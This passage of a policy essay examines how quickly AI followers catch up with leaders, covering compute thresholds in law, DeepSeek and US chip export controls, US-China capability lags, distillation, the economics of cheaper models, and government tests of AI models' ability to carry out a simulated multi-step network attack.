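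Epoch AI replies that the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of around 10²³. Small errors in the measured trends become large when extrapolated that far. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930x, about twice the later figure.

Most of the measured advantage also comes from the switch to transformers, which developers made years ago and which today's followers use too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the newer components they tested helped about equally at every scale they tried. The MIT study also estimated whether compute had become more valuable over time. The estimates suggested that it had, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

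Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Gains like this help small developers directly, although most estimates leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

The objection is a good reason not to assume that a small follower benefits from the full rate measured on the largest models. But the 50-fold fall in the MIT study occurred among small models, so large efficiency gains are possible at that scale. It remains uncertain how much of that progress a follower could achieve without the private methods of a company like Nvidia or the outputs of a larger model.

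### What happens to laws based on a fixed amount of compute

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, and regulators have no agreed test of general capability to use instead. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

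Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ operations today to reach some worrying capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer could reach the same capability in three years with 3.7 × 10²³ operations, one twenty-seventh as many. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer would need 4.6 × 10²². Either model would be far below the legal threshold. At a 60-fold annual decline, the figure would be 4.6 × 10¹⁹, about a fiftieth of what Minitron 4B needed to score 18% on MMLU-Pro. That rate seems very unlikely to last three years, and MIRI's data cover little more than two years.

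Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in chip price performance at about 1.3x a year. At that rate, each operation would cost less than half as much after three years. Combined with the 27-fold fall in the number of operations, this would make the capability about 59 times cheaper.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, because developers keep increasing their budgets. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any given threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. Regulators could therefore supervise many models that are no longer unusual while missing smaller ones with the capability that originally worried them.

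*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, considers what this would mean for an international ban on training above a compute threshold. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, which are easier to hide. The paper considers this loss of control almost impossible to reverse, because a published algorithm can't be withdrawn. It concludes that a pause lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research as well as on compute.

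Scale-dependent gains would slow this erosion, since the small training runs that escape monitoring would benefit less from new techniques. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes such gains as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress will fail unless governments also limit compute, because developers can get more out of existing algorithms by using them at a larger scale.

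A compute threshold for supervising the most advanced models should rise with the leading developers' budgets. A threshold for tracking everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall as quickly as the compute needed to reach that capability, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

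## DeepSeek and the case for chip export controls

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit how much compute Chinese developers can get. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on some important tasks and cost far less to train. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which added step-by-step reasoning to V3. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, while others thought DeepSeek had strengthened the case for them.

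### What the training figure covers

V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of broadly similar ability, took about 30.84 million hours, roughly eleven times as many, on the more powerful H100 (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Part of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek also did some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers and stored information about earlier text more compactly.

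DeepSeek put the cost of this run at about $6 million, or roughly $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out the experiments behind the design, any failed runs and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s, which would have taken about 57 days. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm the number of chips but calculated that it was feasible. Press reports said the company had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. If those reports were right, V3's final run used only about 4% of the company's chips.

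In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, compared DeepSeek's V3 with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that Sonnet had been trained nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars and was still notably better at real-world coding. He judged V3 close in performance to US models that were seven to ten months older.

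He also argued that V3's lower cost was normal. If the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter as much by then. He considered V3 worse than Sonnet by enough to halve the expected cost again, so a model of V3's quality should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, which is a smaller drop than the trend predicts.

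Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and the fourfold and twofold figures are his own guesses. But most of the estimates in the previous section put the yearly fall in compute requirements above fourfold, and a faster trend would make V3 look even less exceptional.

R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, by only four months. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) describes it as the first model to match o1 publicly. Developers make reasoning models by rewarding an ordinary language model for solving problems with checkable answers. In early 2025 they had spent so little on this stage that, as Amodei noted, going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, regardless of their relative compute. Amodei expected this opportunity to disappear as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

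### Did the controls fail?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with limited hardware. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a related argument, that rapid efficiency gains undermine the assumption that competing at the frontier takes huge numbers of the latest chips. On this view, the controls were supposed to keep Chinese developers from reaching a certain level of AI capability, and DeepSeek reached it.

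Supporters of export controls reply that DeepSeek's success was not a fair test of them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND calls the original rules flawed because they allowed Nvidia to sell China chips that were about as effective as the restricted ones. The US government closed that gap in October 2023, but by then DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 older A100 chips and possibly some H800s. Its talented team therefore had chips that were mostly legal when it bought them, and V3 is little evidence of what the team could do without them.

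It is also unclear whether a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient. Amodei thinks its engineers were simply very good, and not much shorter of chips than their American counterparts. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that American companies, which can buy all the chips they can afford, constantly work on efficiency too.

Most of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. As in Hampton's January 2025 example of 01.AI, the controls failed if they were meant to stop China from reaching a given level of AI, but not if they were meant to keep Chinese models behind American ones. Evidence about V3's cost can't show which aim was right.

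Supporters of controls don't all want the same thing. Amodei's essay concerns a future threshold, AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He expected it in 2026 or 2027 and thought it would take millions of chips. He wrote that the controls were not designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that smuggling millions would be hard to hide. He wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance and hoped that a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

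Heim, by contrast, expected Chinese developers to match American models and thought this would matter less than people feared. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can make one flagship product but can't make many products or supply a large market. Likewise, a country with less compute can train one excellent model by giving it priority, but it will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments, and deploy fewer copies of its models. Heim's main concern is the number of "AI employees" each country can put to work.

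### How large the US compute lead is

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute vary widely because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3. That count excludes smuggled chips and weights all chips equally, although American chips are generally more powerful. Heim's commentary puts US compute at roughly ten times China's, but its chart shows 77% for the US and 12% for China, a ratio of 6.4.

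Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its export controls. It also cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

Those percentages are compatible with Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, which reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. The self-sufficiency figure covers only China's own market, while the Huawei comparison is with Nvidia's worldwide production. China can supply much of a small market and still have far less compute than the US.

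The table uses the formula from the second section to convert each ratio into a lag. As before, this assumes that compute requirements fall threefold a year, both budgets triple, and the follower gets no help from the leader's models.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute ratio R | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Shares in Heim's chart, 2025 | 6.4 | 10 |
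| Heim's rounded figure, 2025 | 10 | 13 |
| Projection if the US tightens controls | 11 | 13 |

National compute totals are only a rough guide to the size of a single training run. The CSIS paper argues that China needs just one developer with enough chips, and that it could probably already build clusters as large as the biggest American ones, then about 100,000 chips. If China concentrated its compute in one developer while American companies divided theirs, the compute ratio between the leading developers would be smaller than the ratio between the two countries. The paper predicts that this strategy will stop working once a single model takes millions of chips.

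### Anthropic's goal of a 12–24 month lead

Anthropic wants the US and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. Its paper describes two possible futures. In one, the US has closed the loopholes in its export controls, and Chinese developers don't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese developers trail by a few months, and China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

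Anthropic has a large stake in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and would benefit from restrictions on their chips and on their use of its models. It has also lobbied for strict controls before, and it claimed in an earlier policy document that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The paper's factual claims can still be right, but Anthropic selected and presented them to support a policy it already favoured.

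The goal looks ambitious under the lag formula. At the rates used in the table, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of 9, and a 24-month lead requires 81. If compute requirements fell tenfold a year, those leads would require ratios of 30 and 900. An 11-fold advantage would therefore give the lower end of Anthropic's range at best. To reach the upper end, the US would also have to keep its methods secret, or use its compute to find better ones, which Anthropic expects to happen.

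A lead would also do little about one of the dangers the paper emphasises. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government will use AI to automate surveillance and repression. To monitor its citizens, a government needs a model good enough for the job and enough chips to run it. The model doesn't have to be better than Anthropic's, so a 24-month American lead would delay this use by at most 24 months. A shortage of chips could limit the scale of the surveillance for longer.

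### How far behind Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, using the formula

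*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. CAISI then compares trend lines for the best models from each country, and the American line is about eight months ahead.

The choice of tests explains most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, both scored 96% on one mathematics contest. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, also largely secret, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or the questions can leak into the training data. Leading models also score close to the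 maximum on older tests, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it is unlikely to have deliberately picked tests for their results. But it does have an interest in the outcome, since it told the NIST audience for an earlier DeepSeek evaluation that its work supports American leadership in AI.

Other measurements give shorter lags. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the overall performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to a later assessment by CAISI (2026). That is a lag of about six months, and the gap in hacking ability was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months, but this is not a measure of China's lag specifically, since open-weight models come from several countries and some Chinese models are closed.

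The apparent gap also depends on release dates, because a follower looks closest on the day it releases a model and falls further behind with each American release until it releases another. CAISI's trend compares only publicly released models, and American companies sometimes hold back their best. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The lag behind American companies' best internal models may therefore be longer than eight months.

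Heim's forecast that China would match American models in 2025 did not come true on CAISI's measure, but there is little sign that the American lead has grown either. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind at the end of 2024, and CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in 2026, though their methods differ too much for a precise comparison. If the compute gap has widened, as Anthropic believes, one might expect a longer lag by now. Perhaps the lag grows only slowly as the compute ratio rises, or Chinese developers have learned from American models.

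### What distillation can explain

Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs and train their own models on them. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned this practice, known as distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made this way do not match the originals' full performance, although they may look comparable on selected tests.

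V4 Pro's results fit that description, since it did well on familiar tests and worse on private ones. But they are weak evidence of distillation, because tuning a model to public tests without copying anyone would produce a similar pattern. Much of the public case relies on statements by companies that compete with the accused. In his 2025 essay, Amodei took no position on the reports about DeepSeek and accepted the company's own account of its training.

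The claim that distilled models are always inferior is also doubtful. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested whether models could find and exploit flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered but not published. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, outperformed Opus 4.6. The test had only ten scenarios, all in one field, but Z.ai could hardly have trained for them. A developer can improve on the model it distilled from by adding its own training, particularly for tasks where a computer can check whether the answer worked.

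It is easier for a follower to beat the model it learned from than to overtake the leader. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both newer than Opus 4.6, outperformed GLM-5.1 in the same tests. A follower that relies on distillation has to wait for a model to become available, collect its outputs and train on them, while the leader works on the next model. As in Gan's model of two rival countries, the follower has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer, and once it catches up it has to make its own discoveries.

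A lag of a few months is therefore poor evidence that China could take the lead, or that it would keep up if American companies stopped selling access to their best models. But a country can reach a fixed capability threshold without taking the lead. Once an American model with a given capability is available, distillation may let Chinese developers match that capability long before they could with their own compute alone.

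### Chip policy in 2026

The US has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls since DeepSeek's breakthrough. In late 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the government approved licences for Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies.

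US approval of H200 sales to China did not lead to immediate deliveries. Beijing told its officials in January 2026 to block imports of the chip, and the US Commerce Secretary said in April that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

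Chinese companies also had other sources of compute. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the rules did not then forbid. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Estimates of the compute ratio that leave out smuggled and rented chips therefore overstate the US lead.

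In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued a rule on remote access, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). That is little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek said it used for V3. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

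The rule took effect on 19 November, but it may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. On 30 November, Nvidia announced its own limits on foreign sales, along with software to verify the location of chips in some overseas data centres. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company also supports legislation to give the new rule a firm legal basis.

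### What the controls can achieve

Export controls can delay a follower. Suppose a capability takes a million chips when an American company first reaches it, and the number needed falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated. A Chinese developer with 50,000 chips could then reach it about 26 months later. The delay would be longer if part of the fall came from better chips that China couldn't buy, and shorter if the developer could distil the American model.

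The controls can also reduce how many copies of a model China runs. This benefit could outlast any lead in model quality, because efficiency gains shared by both countries don't change the ratio of copies they can run. The benefit matters most for large-scale work, such as automating research or providing AI services to much of the world, and least for tasks that need only a few copies.

Export controls cannot permanently keep China below a fixed capability level. The US would have to cut China's access to compute as fast as the amount needed to reach that level fell, and chips already in China would remain there. The 50,000 chips in the example are within the range that Amodei said the controls were never designed to stop.

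Open-weight models make denial even less effective, because controls on sales to China don't limit people elsewhere who use Chinese models. CAISI ran its tests of V4 Pro on American H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, and anyone with access to similar hardware can run the same model.

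## Routine economic work: when an older, cheaper capability is enough

A company that wants AI to sort its invoices needs a model that does the job acceptably. Once a model sorts nearly all of them correctly, a more capable one has little left to improve. The company then chooses mainly on price, on how easily the model fits into its existing software, and on what mistakes cost. A follower can win this kind of work without having a model close to the best.

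### When the cheaper model is the better choice

Suppose a leader's model costs $5 a task and succeeds 95% of the time, while a follower's costs $0.50 and succeeds 85% of the time. If each failure costs the company *F* dollars, the expected cost of a task is 5 + 0.05*F* with the leader's model and 0.50 + 0.15*F* with the follower's. The two are equal when *F* is the difference in price divided by the difference in failure rates:

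*F* = 4.50 / 0.10 = $45

| Cost of a failure | Cost per task, leader's model | Cost per task, follower's model |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| $45 | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| $200 | $15.00 | $30.50 |

If an employee earning $60 an hour can redo the failed work in 20 minutes, the failure costs $20 and the follower's model is cheaper. The leader's model is probably worth the extra money if a failure means paying the wrong supplier or losing a customer.

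The leader can win back only some of the cheaper work by improving its model. Even if its model never failed, the break-even point would fall only from $45 to $30. If the follower's success rate rose to 92%, the break-even point would rise to $150.

Lower prices don't necessarily help the follower. If both models became ten times cheaper, the break-even point would fall to $4.50, and many companies would switch to the more reliable model because the saving would no longer justify the extra failures.

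Switching models also costs money, because someone has to connect the new model to the company's software and test it. When each failure costs $10, the follower's model saves $3.50 per task. If switching costs $35,000, the company has to process 10,000 tasks to recover that cost.

### How fast prices have fallen

In December 2022, the cheapest model with roughly the ability of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens. By August 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash offered similar performance for $0.075, about 267 times less. These figures are best treated as approximate because they come from a personal blog post, *A price list for 2036*, which cites a Tsinghua University paper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

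A task that used 20,000 tokens cost 40 cents at the 2022 price and less than a fifth of a cent at the 2024 price. By then, the model's price was almost irrelevant to a company satisfied with GPT-3.5's output.

More recent estimates of the pace differ. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running entire benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, which accounts for newer models often using more tokens to answer the same question. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The researchers attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. More efficient small models, like those that Mertens and colleagues studied, probably explain part of the decline.

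Prices fell much more slowly for modest abilities. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Routine work may therefore benefit less from future price cuts than one would expect from the headline figure.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a slower decline using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Developers rarely cut the prices of existing models. Almost all the decline came from new models that were more capable at a similar price, and the constant-capability price index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

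Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they measured. Zhu's index covers the full range of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate covers only the best value. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price of a model above each of two fixed capability levels, and those prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year, or about 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold. The two studies also cover different periods and measure capability differently. Zhu's main estimate depends on the choice of tests, dropping from 40% to 29% a year when six that may have leaked into training data are left out.

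Companies care more about the price of a completed task than the price of a token, but the evidence on task prices is weaker. Zhu published a result on task prices in August 2026 but withdrew it in November. It relied on a single measurement, from mid-2026, of how many tokens each model used, which Zhu had applied to all the earlier months. Depending on the method, the revised estimates range from a substantial rise to a substantial fall, and all are consistent with no change. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI study, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data cover too few of the same models to test that estimate.

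Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. This widens the price gap between the leader's newest model and an adequate older one, and makes the follower's model attractive for more kinds of work.

### What buyers choose

The discount on open-weight models is about as large as the one in the example. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Open-weight models, including those of DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results. The discount was still about 90% in the 2026 version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis.

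Even so, open-weight models consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and their share declined after August 2025. Chinese models' share was smaller, because the open-weight total includes models from Meta and other Western developers. The figure could understate how much Western companies rely on Chinese models, since OpenRouter's data doesn't cover the use of models that companies download and run on their own computers.

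Open-weight models' share of spending was probably far lower than their share of use. If they handled 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they would account for about 4% of spending. A follower can therefore do a lot of useful work while the leader keeps most of the revenue.

Demand for the best models varies by task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation and role-play used much weaker ones. The researchers conclude that for many uses, the frontier models' extra ability doesn't seem to justify their price.

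Buyers also responded only weakly to price differences. When one supplier of a model cut its price by 10%, its sales of that model rose by only slightly more than 10%, although other suppliers sold the same model. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. These habits help a leader keep customers who could manage with something cheaper.

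Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence that many companies will pay for a leading developer's models. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the company took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

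Revenue growth has slowed, however, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. The $567 million loss was about 3% of revenue, so a small price increase could have covered it if customers had stayed.

We can't tell from the revenue figures how much of this work required a frontier model. Some customers may have stayed because switching was inconvenient. But even the best models still can't do many tasks, which gives buyers a reason to pay for improvements. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

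The leader can keep finding customers even if each job requires only a fixed level of capability. When its newest model becomes good enough for a more demanding job, the leader can charge a high price until followers catch up. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant even though the price of any given level of capability fell sharply, which suggests that buyers kept moving to better models. Anthropic's new models also gained customers mainly from its older ones.

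### Which countries benefit

A country gains from AI by using it, whether or not its own companies make the best models. Heim's RAND commentary therefore focuses on how many AI workers each country can run. He expects the US's ability to run more of them to strengthen its economy and widen its advantage over time.

Open-weight models support Heim's argument. An American company can run a Chinese model on American chips, so when a follower makes a cheap, adequate model, the country with the most compute also benefits. China's developers may earn little from this, since anyone can offer the same model and competition keeps the price low.

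The US still appears to have a large advantage in compute. In *The moat illusion*, Oxford Economics judges that the American lead is shrinking quickly in models but holding up reasonably well in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of how many AI agents a country can run, because memory and the connections between chips also matter. Epoch AI found that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A country with ten times a rival's computing power could therefore run more or fewer than ten times as many agents, depending on its chips.

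Companies that have the capacity may not use it well. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past shifts in economic power depended less on who invented general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, than on who spread them through the economy. These technologies can improve many industries, but they take decades to do so.

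In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led the world in the chemical industry. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and mass production across its factories, partly because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading industrial power. Ding makes a similar argument about the late 20th century, when Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics but the United States adopted computers more widely.

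If AI follows this pattern, a follower with adequate models and a workforce that knows how to use them could gain more than a leader whose best models stay in a few companies. This doesn't necessarily favour China. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

A few industrial revolutions are not much evidence for a general rule, and AI might differ from earlier technologies in two ways. A factory owner could copy a production method without access to the inventor's machines, but every use of AI takes compute, so a shortage of chips could limit adoption even where the workforce is skilled. Introducing AI might also take fewer skilled people if AI can do much of that work itself.

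### Whether an early lead could compound

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would grow instead of eroding. The report defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the leader's gains feed further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Like Ding, Sytsma gives great weight to how widely a country uses AI, but in Sytsma's model wide use can also improve the technology and pay for more chips.

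The model follows two countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how extensively they use it and in their hardware. Without a hardware shortage, and after any initial head start has ended, the first two gaps change as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

change in quality gap = β × usage gap − *a* × quality gap

change in usage gap = ρ × quality gap − *b* × usage gap

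Here β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. The rates *a* and *b* measure how quickly the gaps would close by themselves, as the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it. If *a* and *b* are positive, the gaps grow when βρ is greater than *ab*.

Suppose that each gap would halve in five years by itself, so *a* and *b* are both about 0.14. Suppose also that the initial gaps in quality and use are equal and that investment adjusts quickly. If β and ρ are both 0.10, the follower catches up slowly: a leader that starts with twice the follower's income still has 1.4 times as much after 17 years. If β and ρ are both 0.20, a twofold income lead grows to fourfold in under 12 years and 16-fold in about 23. Sytsma calls this feedback a development flywheel.

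A hardware shortage can produce a different kind of feedback. It limits how widely the leader can use AI, but the leader can spend its higher income on more chips, use AI more, and learn from the experience. The shortage then protects the leader because the follower can't afford to expand as quickly.

The remaining route is for better AI to speed up AI research directly, so that *a* becomes negative and the quality gap grows by itself.

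Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions about these rates. His shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that in 40% to 60% of them, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower, with its lead still growing. The share depended on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded.

Those percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities. They also rely heavily on AI speeding up its own development, which played a part in 96% of the cases that reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations, or about 2%, reached that gap through wider use and reinvestment alone, and almost all of those depended on the hardware feedback. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that ordinary commercial success would give a leader lasting dominance.

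Several other assumptions favour a growing gap. The model treats AI as a reliable, perfect substitute for human labour, although Sytsma finds that dropping perfect substitution doesn't necessarily prevent dominance. The model also keeps the follower's ability to catch up constant, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma acknowledges that if that ability increased with the gap, the leader's advantage might level off at a very high but finite value.

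The economic model also has no capability thresholds. Better AI always raises output, so AI never becomes good enough at a task such as sorting invoices that further improvement stops mattering. That assumption may be reasonable for a whole economy in which people keep finding harder work for AI, but it removes the main reason a follower's older AI might be sufficient.

The follower may still have time to respond. The median simulation took about ten years to reach a 100-fold gap when AI sped up its own development, and about 14.5 years when it didn't. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its ability to expand. When the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, the policy still prevented the gap in more than 90% of the cases driven by use and reinvestment, but only 12% of those driven by self-improving AI. Weaker measures taken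 earlier worked better than stronger ones taken later.

These results all concern relative income. If two countries start with equal incomes and one becomes 30 times as rich while the other becomes three times as rich, the second ends up with a tenth of its rival's income. Its people are still three times as rich as before, and its older AI models still do the work that made them richer. But its rival can outbid it for chips and spend ten times as much on the military.

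## Hacking ability: from Claude Mythos Preview to open-weight models in 2026

A company can decide whether a follower's cheaper model is good enough to sort its invoices, but it can't control which model an attacker uses against its network. If the attacker's model is good enough to break in, a better model helps only if someone has already used it to strengthen the network.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could turn software flaws into working exploits with little human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that nearly matched it on one of the main tests of exploit-writing. British and American government institutes tested several of the models released in between, so the spread of this ability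 is unusually easy to trace.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, runs a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. A full attack on it takes 32 sequential steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. A model starts with initial access to the network and must do the rest by itself, using at most 100 million tokens.

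AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April. Kimi K3 was released 100 days after that date, and the release of its weights was planned for day 111, a lag of 3.3 to 3.6 months. Anthropic must have had its model for some time before the announcement, so the lag since a model first crossed the threshold is somewhat longer.

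Ten attempts are too few to show that a model with three successes is better than a model with one. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 is much more clearly behind the newest closed models, the best of which completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

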